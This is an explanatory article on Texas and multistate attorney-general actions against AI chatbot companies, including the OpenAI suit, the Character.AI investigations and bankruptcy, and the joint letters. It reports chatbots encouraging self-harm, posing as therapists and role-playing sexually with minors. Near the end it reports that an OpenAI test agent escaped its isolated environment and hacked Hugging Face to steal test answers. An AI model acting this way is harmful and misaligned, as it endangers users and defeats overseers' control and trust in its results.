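# The Texas Attorney General's Office and Other State Attorneys General on AI Chatbots

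## What can a state attorney general do about an AI chatbot, and which laws does Texas use?

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state and can investigate and sue companies on behalf of its residents. Since 2024, state attorneys general have been the main US officials acting against AI chatbot companies over harm to children and other users. The Texas office, under the Republican Ken Paxton, acted early, opening an investigation of the chatbot company Character.AI in December 2024. It sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026, according to Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). Much of this work relies on ordinary consumer-protection law, and the main Texas statute dates from 1973.

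An attorney general who sues a chatbot company represents the state, not any particular child or parent. The law firm Locke Lord (2016) describes such a claim as a regulatory action meant to remove deceptive practices from the market. The state can therefore sue even if no family has, and its case can continue after a family settles.

### The lawsuits of late 2024

Private lawsuits drew the attorneys general's attention to chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI makes companion chatbots, which play a character or friend and keep up a personal conversation over weeks or months. Garcia (2025) later told a Senate committee that companies had "intentionally designed their chatbot products to hook our children". In December 2024 the same lawyers filed a *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations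 of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) for the Texas families of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. They alleged that a chatbot had encouraged the boy to harm himself and had told him that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his time online. The families wanted a court to take the product offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects. Their complaint opened with a 2023 letter in which 54 attorneys general had warned about AI and children in general terms. The lawsuits gave those officials a named company, a product and specific conversations. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle the families' suits, Law360 reported, so the allegations have not been tested at trial.

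### From a warning to a lawsuit

The mildest thing an attorney general can do is issue a public warning, such as a press release for parents about a product. Several attorneys general can also send a joint letter stating a position or making demands, often through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). A company can ignore either one without breaking any law, but it may face a larger penalty later. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a court that sets a penalty must consider whether the company knew its conduct was illegal, and a letter from dozens of attorneys general is decent evidence that the company had been told.

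The first step with legal force is the civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents or answers before any lawsuit is filed. In Texas, the office needs only to believe that a company has documents relevant to a possible violation. The demand must name the statute, describe the documents with reasonable specificity and set a return date, and the office can serve it on companies outside Texas. The office can also require written statements and question people under oath. A company that objects has at most 20 days to ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand for documents. If the company refuses to comply, the office has to ask a judge to enforce the demand, and the company risks contempt of court only if it disobeys the judge's final order. Hiding or destroying documents to avoid a demand is a crime punishable by up to a year in county jail. The office generally has to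 keep what it receives confidential unless it uses the material to enforce the law, which is one reason the public tends to learn little about an investigation before it ends in a settlement or a lawsuit.

A settlement binds a company only to what it agrees to do. The Texas code provides for an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that a court must approve. The company admits nothing, though it may have to give money back to customers. If it later breaks the promise, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the state's case unless the company rebuts it. The families of injured users can still sue.

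In a lawsuit the state can seek civil penalties, compensation for identifiable people, and an injunction, which is a court order that requires a company to do something or stop doing it. An injunction could require a chatbot company to change its product, which may matter more than the money. The office must normally contact the company at least seven days before it sues, but stopping the conduct in that time doesn't by itself end the case. The penalty for disobeying an injunction is oddly small, at up to $10,000 per violation and no more than $50,000 in total.

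### The Deceptive Trade Practices Act

These powers come from the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer-protection law, passed in 1973. It bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce and lists 34 examples. Most don't concern software, but a few fit chatbot companies well. A business may not claim that its product has characteristics, uses or benefits that it lacks, or that it meets a standard of quality that it doesn't. It also may not withhold what it knows about a product to draw a consumer into a transaction. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers when its own tests show otherwise would probably violate each of these rules.

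The attorney general has less to prove than a private plaintiff. Consumers who sue over deception must point to one of the listed acts and show that they relied on it to their detriment and that it caused economic loss or mental anguish. The attorney general can sue under the general ban alone, according to the *Texas* chapter of a survey of consumer law. But with some exceptions, the DTPA does not apply to a cause of action for bodily injury, death or mental anguish. A state case under the DTPA is therefore best understood as a case about what the company told its customers or failed to tell them. A child's suicide may help show that a claim of safety was false, but a DTPA case does not replace a wrongful-death suit.

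The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* halved it from $20,000 in 2019. In 2025, Holt proposed restoring the higher figure in *H.B. No. 3081*, but the code still had $10,000 in August 2026. If the conduct aimed to take money or property from people aged 65 or over, the court can add a penalty of up to $250,000.

Ten thousand dollars is nothing to a large AI company, so everything depends on the multiplication. Here is a hypothetical example. A company falsely advertises its companion chatbot as safe for teenagers, and 20,000 Texas teenagers open accounts. If the court counts one violation per account, the ceiling is

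20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million.

If the court counts the advertisement itself as a single violation, the maximum penalty is $10,000. The penalty section contains no rule for counting violations. It directs the judge or jury to weigh the seriousness of the violation, the company's history and the amount needed to deter the company from repeating it, so an actual award could fall far below the maximum.

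### The SCOPE Act, and what the courts left of it

The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act), in force since September 2024, is more specific. A covered company must have users register their age before they open an account. For a user it knows to be under 18, it may collect only the personal data it needs. Unless a verified parent agrees otherwise, it may not share or sell the data, track the child's precise location, show targeted advertising or let the child make purchases. It must give parents tools to control privacy settings and limit time on the service. It must also filter out content that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation. A child can bypass most of these protections by entering a false birth date, unless a parent or another source alerts the company.

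For many chatbots, the definition in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* makes it doubtful that the law applies. Nearly all the duties apply only to a service that connects users so that they can "socially interact with other users", allows them to create a public or semi-public profile, and lets them post content that other users can see. Services that mainly offer content the company itself generates or selects are also exempt if any chat or comment feature is incidental. A service where one person types to one AI model does not look much like a covered service, though an app whose users publish characters for each other comes closer.

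Paxton's office reads the Act more broadly. In its release on the Character.AI investigation, it asserted that the Act's protections "extend to how minors interact with AI products", without mentioning the definition. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the office has since included a SCOPE Act count in its suit against OpenAI. That count looks like the more vulnerable part of the case.

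The Act has also been in litigation for most of its existence. Two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice, sued before it took effect, and on August 30, 2024, a federal district court blocked the filtering duty. Students and others also sued, and in February 2025 the same court blocked the filtering duty again, along with two advertising rules and a requirement that sites with a large share of sexual material verify their visitors' ages. Texas appealed both orders.

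On July 24, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the block on the filtering duty and lifted the other blocks (Judge Dana Douglas, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, 2026). The students and their co-plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the filtering and advertising rules because they had not shown that those rules were likely to harm them. The Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas age-verification requirement in 2025. Under the July ruling, Texas may not enforce the filtering duty, or a related duty to keep algorithms from undermining the filter, while the case continues, but it may enforce the privacy limits, parental tools, age registration, age verification and advertising rules. CCIA's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reaffirms Bar on Restrictive Texas Internet Law* (2026) wrongly gives the impression that the whole Act is blocked.

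The surviving block rests on Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, and that reasoning matters for chatbots. Section 230 shields online services from liability as the publisher of what other people post, and it overrides conflicting state laws (federal preemption). Douglas reasoned that a duty to filter is a duty to police other people's posts. Judge James Ho disagreed, reasoning that a company that curates a feed is engaging in its own speech.

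A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so Section 230 arguably gives the company less protection for them. The Texas families relied on this point. Their *Complaint* argued that Character.AI "is not a social media product" and does not run on third-party content. A state that wants to use the SCOPE Act has to argue nearly the opposite, that the product is social enough to fit the Act's definition. It can probably do so safely when enforcing the duties on data sharing and parental tools, since neither requires a company to police posts. The Act gives Texas much less help with harmful conversations, which are what the parents were complaining about.

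### The privacy law and the AI law

The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), in force since July 2024, does not require that users interact with one another, so a chatbot company can fall under it more easily. A company covered by the act must publish a clear privacy notice that states what kinds of personal data it processes, why, and what kinds it shares with others. It must also get consent before processing sensitive data, which includes data revealing a person's health diagnosis or sexuality. People tell chatbots a great deal about both. Consent requires a clear affirmative act, and clicking to accept broad terms of use does not count.

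The TDPSA's special rule for children requires companies to follow federal children's privacy law when handling the data of those under 13. A 15-year-old gets the same protection as an adult, which is weaker than Paxton's description of the law's "strict notice and consent requirements" for minors' data might suggest. Only the attorney general can enforce the TDPSA, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. A company avoids a lawsuit if it fixes the problem within 30 days of a notice and documents the fix.

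Texas also has a law specifically about AI, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. It bans systems whose sole purpose is to produce child sexual abuse imagery or unlawful sexual deepfakes, and it bans intentionally building or distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child. The act also bans intentional unlawful discrimination and systems built solely to infringe constitutional rights, and it bars government bodies from using AI for social scoring or certain biometric identification.

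Only the attorney general can enforce the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), though licensing agencies can add sanctions afterwards. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure. But the office must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and the company can avoid the suit by curing the violation in that time. A company is also not liable for someone else's use of its system in a banned way. The bigger obstacle is that the state must prove intent. Critics of companion chatbots usually complain that the company built them to hold people's attention and was careless about the consequences, and it is much harder to prove that the company intended self-harm. Enforcement became less certain still when Governor Greg Abbott signed the act, because he wanted state agencies to make sure that Texas kept its federal funding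 if federal law came to prohibit states from enforcing AI rules.

The old DTPA's general ban on deception has no such intent requirement, and the act gives companies no right to cure. The ban applies to a chatbot just as it does to a social network or a used car. When the state brings a DTPA case, Texas courts look for guidance to federal interpretations of the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Most states have a similar general law, often modelled on the same federal ban, so their attorneys general can bring much the same case against a chatbot company without waiting for an AI statute.

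## What has Texas done on its own?

The Texas office used the DTPA's ban on deception against an AI company before it investigated any chatbot. In September 2024 it settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General said at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time.

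### A hospital product's error rate

The dispute was over the "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 that Pieces advertised. A hallucination is output that is false or misleading. Privacy World (2024) gives the same figure as 0.001% and reports that Pieces also used it for "critical" hallucinations. Paxton's investigators concluded that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. A hospital could reasonably rely on such a figure to decide how closely doctors need to check the summaries, so a wrong one is dangerous even if no injured patient has been identified.

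Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance in which it denied violating the DTPA (Troutman Pepper, 2024). It promised accurate disclosures about its products and paid no penalty. The agreement runs for five years, though the office can rescind it after one year if Pieces asks. The company told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. Because the case settled, the office never had to prove the true rate.

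The deception case against Pieces was fairly easy to bring because the company had published a precise figure about its product's output, and an investigator could ask how the company had measured it. A chatbot company that calls its product safe for teenagers usually gives no figure to check.

### Fifteen companies in December 2024

On December 12, 2024, days after the Texas families sued Character.AI, Paxton announced investigations of that company and fourteen others, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. The Record's *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies* identified Character.AI by the families' allegation that its chatbot had suggested a teenager kill his parents. In its own announcement, the office cited the data and parental-control rules of the SCOPE Act and the TDPSA. It did not mention the families' allegation or accuse any of the fifteen companies of a specific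 violation.

The emphasis on data fits the office's other work at the time. In June 2024 Paxton set up a team to protect Texans' data from misuse by "tech, AI, and other companies", according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*. Paxton presented the Character.AI investigation alongside a suit against General Motors over drivers' data and a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta over facial recognition. The office may also have focused on data because the August 2024 court order had blocked the SCOPE Act's filtering duty, the part of the law closest to the families' complaint.

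### Chatbots posing as therapists

On August 18, 2025, the office announced civil investigative demands to Character.AI and to Meta over AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots. It had changed its legal theory and was now investigating deception under consumer-protection law. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals, invented qualifications and offered "private, trustworthy counseling services". The companies' terms of service allowed them to log conversations and use them to target advertising and develop their algorithms. PPC Land reports that the demands covered data collection, AI training methods and safeguards for minors.

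The confidentiality allegation looks like the easier one to prove. The state would need a chatbot transcript containing a promise of privacy and a copy of the terms that contradict it. A company could answer that it had disclosed the logging in those terms. But few people read them, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the promise.

The therapist allegation is more complicated, because users of both services can design their own characters. If a user publishes a character called "licensed psychologist", the company can say that the false credential came from the user. That defense is weaker when the company's own model invents a license number or a degree in conversation. The Texas theory therefore depends on treating a chatbot's replies as the company's representations to a consumer. The office didn't need to do this in the Pieces case, because Pieces had made the claim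 itself in its advertising. The August release described the behavior of AI chatbots in general and quoted no conversation from either company's product, so it is hard to tell how much evidence the office had when it sent the demands.

### What became of the two investigations

Texas appears to have announced no results from its investigations of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio. The August 2025 release called the SCOPE Act investigation of Character.AI "existing", so it was still open eight months after the office announced it. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, when Texas had been investigating the company for thirteen months. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) identified Kentucky's suit as the first chatbot harm case by any state.

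Meanwhile, in 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it called "extraordinary" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company faced private lawsuits and pressure from several governments at the time, so there is little basis for crediting Texas in particular.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a coalition of states told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The assets for sale included users' chats, the kind of data Texas had been investigating under its privacy laws since 2024. Texas is not among the 41 states Giella lists as opposing the sale of the chats. If the office brings a case, it will be seeking penalties from a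 company in bankruptcy.

Meta settled with Texas for more than $1 billion in August 2026, but over a different complaint. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the states had accused Meta of designing its social media platforms to be addictive to children, and that Meta agreed to stricter age checks and other protections. The settlement therefore doesn't show that the therapist allegations were sound.

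Because of the confidentiality rules, both investigations may still be open even though the office has been silent about them. But nearly two years after the first announcement, the public has no finding, settlement or lawsuit to help it judge the office's claims about these two chatbots.

### The suit against OpenAI

Texas first sued a chatbot company on October 23, 2026, when it filed suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County district court. The office had taken the same legal approach against Snap, Roblox and Discord. Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* shows that the Snap suit used the same two statutes in the same county. The OpenAI petition is 67 pages long and names six OpenAI entities, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Texas wants to hold Altman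 personally responsible for decisions and statements that it says contributed to the violations. The state's outside lawyers include Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment.

The petition has one count under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act. In the DTPA count, Texas alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT, failed to warn of its dangers, and offered children unsuitable content without adequate age checks. Texas attributes the company's growth, from a valuation of about $17 billion to more than $1.4 trillion in four years, to "a web of deceit".

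Much of the petition's force comes from three incidents already at issue in other lawsuits, which Bot Mutiny summarizes:

- Sam Nelson, whom the state describes as a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly advised him that he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with the sedative Xanax.
- Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, allegedly put questions to ChatGPT in the period before a 2025 shooting there that killed two people and injured six.
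- Jesse Van Rootselaar allegedly had extensive conversations with ChatGPT before killing nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Only Nelson's death has an obvious connection to Texas. The DTPA generally excludes claims for injury or death, so the incidents serve mainly as evidence that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI represented. The shootings could also help show that the company knew of a danger and withheld it from Texans, but the dates matter, because a death in 2025 can't show what OpenAI knew when it made a promise in 2023.

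### Which statements does Texas call false?

Texas alleges that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety", and falsely presents itself as having human emotions in order to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

The reliability claim seems the weakest. OpenAI has long displayed a notice in ChatGPT that it can make mistakes, and a general assurance of quality is much harder to disprove than the error rate that Pieces advertised. Texas would have a stronger case if it challenged a specific statement, such as a benchmark score that OpenAI knew to be misleading.

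The safety claim is stronger, especially if OpenAI's internal tests or user reports contradicted what it told parents. Florida's attorney general took a more pointed approach to OpenAI in June. The *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's page on parental controls. A judge can compare a page like that with how the controls worked.

The claim about human emotions uses the theory behind the August 2025 demands, that a chatbot's replies can themselves be deceptive statements by the company. If a court accepts that theory, Texas can look for violations in millions of conversations; otherwise, it has to rely on advertisements, interviews, policy pages and failures to warn. OpenAI could respond that users know they are talking to a machine, though that defense is probably stronger when the users are adults than when they are lonely 13-year-olds.

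Texas already interprets the DTPA very broadly when applying it to a company's ordinary public statements. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, point out that the state's petition against Roblox relied on a 2009 blog post and a 2013 interview in *Wired*. On the state's reading, a statement can be deceptive even if it never reached a consumer. The OpenAI petition similarly opens with a 2015 remark it attributes to Altman, that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". This flippant warning may help show that Altman thought AI was dangerous, but it can hardly count as a false promise of safety.

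### Does ChatGPT fall under the SCOPE Act?

The SCOPE Act count should fail as applied to a teenager's basic use of ChatGPT, regardless of what OpenAI did. Except for its rule on largely sexual sites, the Act covers only services on which users interact with one another, and a teenager who types questions to ChatGPT is not interacting with another user.

The Texas Attorney General's guidance, *Securing Children Online Through Parental Empowerment (“SCOPE”) Act*, also tells businesses that the law "will primarily apply" to platforms for social interaction between users. In the Fifth Circuit's July ruling, Douglas described the Act as a law that "regulates social media websites". In August 2026, Texas asked the court to revisit that ruling and, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026), defended the Act as a regulation of "social-media companies'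 own speech and expressive products", but two months later it was applying the Act to a chatbot.

Texas could argue that ChatGPT is a social service because users can share conversations, chat in groups and publish custom chatbots. OpenAI would then invoke the exemption for company-generated content, which allows incidental social features, and most people probably don't use ChatGPT to meet other people. Character.AI fits the SCOPE Act better because its users create characters, so Texas had a better legal basis for investigating Character.AI under the act than for the claim it took to court over ChatGPT. Texas has never publicly concluded that investigation.

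Even if a court applied the Act to ChatGPT, the state's allegations would only partly fit it. Texas alleges that free ChatGPT "has no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" and that the paid version asks for an age without checking it. But the Act requires most covered services only to register users' ages, not to verify them. Asking paying users for their age may therefore be enough, while letting people open free accounts without asking would not be. The registration duty doesn't apply when someone uses ChatGPT without an account.

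The allegations about parents are stronger. The Act does require a company to verify a parent's identity and relationship to the child, and Texas alleges that OpenAI checks neither. It also alleges that OpenAI fails to give verified parents the required tools, such as a way to limit the sharing or sale of a child's data. The July ruling left both duties enforceable. This part of the count could therefore succeed if Texas can satisfy the definition, which is very uncertain. Losing this count would not end the case, because the DTPA count does not depend on it and carries the same maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation.

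### The orders Texas wants

Besides penalties, Texas wants OpenAI to give up the gains from its alleged violations. The petition seeks more than $1 million, a minimum that penalties for a little over a hundred violations would exceed. The proposed injunction would affect OpenAI far more. Texas asks the court to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state, to require proper age verification and to restrict features that encourage compulsive use. OpenAI also could not release any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed its safety guardrails and approved the release.

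The ban on minors goes well beyond the SCOPE Act, which lets children use covered services with limits on their data and supervision by their parents. It also fits poorly with the state's complaint about missing parental tools, because a company with no underage users in Texas would not need those tools there. To keep minors out, OpenAI would also have to check the ages of Texas adults, and it could object that this restricts lawful speech. The Fifth Circuit declined to decide the constitutional questions about the SCOPE Act in July, so its ruling offers the state little help against that objection.

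The evaluator would give a county court power over the release of frontier AI models to about 30 million people. The AI law that the Texas legislature passed in 2025 includes no such review. When Pieces allegedly overstated its product's accuracy, the office agreed to a settlement requiring accurate disclosure, the natural remedy for a false claim. To get the evaluator, Texas will have to persuade a judge that honest warnings from OpenAI would not be enough. It has a plausible argument for children, who may not heed a warning, but that argument is much weaker for a rule that would delay every new model for every adult in the state.

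OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Tribune's request for comment on the day of the filing. The closest it has come to a public answer is a statement about similar suits that eight other states had filed nine days earlier. In that statement, Radar Digital reports, the company pointed to its parental controls and its protections for different age groups, and acknowledged that no safety system is perfect. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the Texas petition.

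## Which joint letters did Texas sign, and which did it leave unsigned?

State attorneys general sent six main joint letters on AI between 2023 and 2025, and Texas signed two. One was a letter to Congress that all 50 states signed. The other went to Meta in May 2025 from Republican offices only. The other four were bipartisan letters sent in 2025, and according to the official signature lists, Texas is the only state that signed none of them. Some press accounts wrongly list Texas as a signer.

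| Date | Recipient | Signers | Parties | Main demand | Did Texas sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 5, 2023 | Congress | 54 | Both | Study AI-made child abuse images and legislate | Yes |
| May 16, 2025 | Congress | 40 | Both | Reject a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | No |
| May 27, 2025 | Meta | 28 | Republican | Answer questions about sexual role-play by chatbots | Yes |
| August 25, 2025 | 13 AI companies | 44 | Both | Keep chatbots from sexualizing or harming children | No |
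| November 25, 2025 | Congress | 36 | Both | Keep a ban on state AI laws out of the defense bill | No |
| December 9, 2025 | The same 13 companies | 42 | Both | Test chatbots, warn users, set up recalls | No |
| August 3, 2026 | OpenAI | 15 | Republican | Preserve records and stop certain hacking tests | Yes |
| November 2026 | Bankruptcy court | 42 | Both | Reject the terms for selling Character.AI users' chats | No |

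Some totals include the District of Columbia and US territories. The last row is a court filing, not a letter.

The 2023 letter, which NAAG sent for attorneys general, asked Congress to study how people use AI to make child sexual abuse material (NAAG, 2023). It wasn't about chatbot conversations, and hardly any politician would refuse to sign it, so we can learn little from Texas's signature about the office's views on AI companies.

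### What the letters told the companies

The May 2025 letter to Meta followed an April report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta's AI assistant in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp could take on personas, some made by the company with celebrities' voices and others made by users. The newspaper reported that a persona with the voice of the wrestler John Cena had engaged in sexual role-play with a test user who identified as a 14-year-old girl. Meta employees had reportedly warned that looser limits would give underage users access to this kind of role-play.

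The South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and 27 other offices sent Meta six questions and gave it two weeks, until June 10, to answer. They asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow romantic or sexual role-play, whether minors could still use that role-play, whether it involved personas presented as children, and whether Meta intended to stop either practice. They also objected that Meta's guide for parents said its AI tools were available to everyone but didn't mention romantic role-play. That objection would fit easily into a DTPA case. Meta does not appear to have published its answers.

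By August, the public had learned of internal Meta documents that allowed its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. These were more damaging than the April report because they concerned the company's own rules. In *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, contrasted an algorithm that goes astray, which a company can fix, with people who adopt guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming".

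Texas did not sign the letter that Skrmetti and 43 colleagues sent to Meta, OpenAI, Google, Character.AI and nine other companies, although the letter cited the Texas families' lawsuit against Character.AI. The signers wanted company policies to include guardrails against sexualizing children, and they warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it". They also said the companies had a legal obligation to children "as consumers", according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*. The letter proposed no specific enforcement action, as NAAG acknowledged. A week before the letter, Paxton had announced his office's own investigation of Meta and Character.AI.

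The December letter went further, covering adults as well as children and addressing sycophantic and delusional outputs, meaning replies that flatter users or reinforce false beliefs. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the deaths the signers cited, including those of a 76-year-old in New Jersey and a 14-year-old in Florida, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The attorneys general wanted safety testing, clear warnings and procedures for recalling a chatbot. They asked the companies to schedule meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey and to commit to changes by January 16, 2026. There appears to be no public record of how each company replied.

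### The dispute over federal preemption

The other two letters that Texas did not sign in 2025 went to Congress and concerned whether states could keep enforcing their own AI laws. On May 16, forty attorneys general objected to a budget bill that would have suspended enforcement for ten years. Skrmetti soon connected the bill to chatbots, warning in the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025) that if it passed, Meta's conduct would be "just the first of many AI-based horrors". The Senate rejected the suspension 99 to 1, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

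Supporters of the moratorium tried again in November with President Trump's backing. Thirty-six attorneys general urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the annual defense bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new dangers, and pointed to existing state laws on deepfakes, spam calls and rent-setting algorithms. According to NAAG, they didn't object to federal regulation itself but wanted Congress to develop it with the states.

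In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It directs the federal attorney general's office to challenge some of them in court and the commerce secretary to look for conflicts with federal policy, with an exception for child safety laws, according to FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws*. In June 2026 the White House and Congress were still negotiating a deal that would trade limits on state AI laws for support for children's online safety legislation. They had not agreed on any text, Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported.

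Paxton appears to have made no public statement on preemption. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that accuses Paxton and Governor Abbott of deferring to Trump, treated their response to the order as an open question. By contrast, State Senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, led a group of nine Republicans and seven Democrats who asked the state's two US senators to oppose any federal attempt to restrict state AI rules, according to The Texas Tribune. Quotations from her are easy to misattribute to the attorney general because they share a surname.

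The attorney general's silence is a little surprising, since only that office can enforce the Texas AI act and a broad moratorium could make the act useless. But the office has relied mainly on the DTPA, which covers all kinds of products. Depending on its wording, a ban on AI-specific laws might not affect the DTPA, and an exception for child safety would also help Texas. The office may therefore have had less to lose than a state that depends on newer AI statutes.

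Not signing a letter is also weak evidence that a state supports preemption. Colorado did not sign the November letter, but its Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, separately urged Congress to reject a "blanket and broad moratorium" (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). Texas does not appear to have sent anything comparable.

### Joint actions in 2026

In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, about sexual images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. One analysis had found that Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour during one day, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). The signers considered the problem partly a design choice, because xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content. They wanted the company to remove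 the existing images and stop Grok from making more.

Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania, but not Texas, led the letter, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Klibanoff reported that Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, was funding Paxton's US Senate campaign when Texas sued OpenAI, an xAI competitor, in October. The funding is a fair reason to ask whether Texas treats the two companies evenly, though it doesn't show why the office acted in any particular case.

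A group of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that they wanted internal documents on user data, the safety of minors and advertising, and that New York and Colorado were among the leaders. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively". Accounts of the group's size differ. The Associated Press story in PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) mentions "several states", while The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) puts the number at 42. The states do not seem to have published a list of participants, so it is unclear whether Texas is among them. Texas sued alone in October.

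Texas did join an August 2026 letter to OpenAI about a different danger. In July, OpenAI had tested the hacking ability of an AI agent in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agent escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI didn't know its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

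The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other Republicans, including Paxton, told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records. They also wanted assurances that whistleblowers would not face retaliation, and they called on OpenAI to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. The preservation demand is the most likely to matter in practice, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks sanctions in a later lawsuit. Alabama followed with a subpoena and an investigation under its own deceptive-practices law, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

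### The Character.AI bankruptcy

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general told the court what they would want from any buyer. Several of them, including Illinois, had been investigating the company since 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They had tried and failed to negotiate safety terms with the company before it filed. Their conditions, which Bot Mutiny summarizes, included age checks that don't rely on a birth date the user types in, the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists, and a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale. The company had already restricted minors' chats voluntarily, so the states worried that a buyer could reverse this.

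In November the states objected to the sale itself. The assets included the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The proposed terms would not have required the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The states wanted the court to reject those terms or at least keep children's chats out of the sale.

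At the coalition's urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to assess the sale, Giella reported. Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not be transferred. That formally meets part of the states' minimum demand. But the states believe that the company recorded many minors as adults because it checked ages poorly, and those children's chats could still go to the buyer.

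Texas is not on the November list and does not appear to have filed its own objection. Its attorney general announced an investigation of Character.AI two years earlier but has left the bargaining to other states. Texans with Character.AI accounts will still benefit from any protection the coalition obtains.

### Why did Texas stay out?

The most obvious explanation is a quarrel with NAAG, which sent the August and November letters of 2025. Paxton withdrew Texas from the association in May 2022, as did the attorneys general of Missouri and Montana for their states. Alabama had left the year before. Lucas (2022), in *Citing ‘Leftward Shift,’ 3 More Republicans Exit National Attorneys General Group*, reports that the three complained that NAAG's "leftward shift" had become "intolerable" and that it had not answered their concerns about how it managed its money. NAAG replied that they were welcome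 back at any time. It is unclear whether any of the four states has rejoined.

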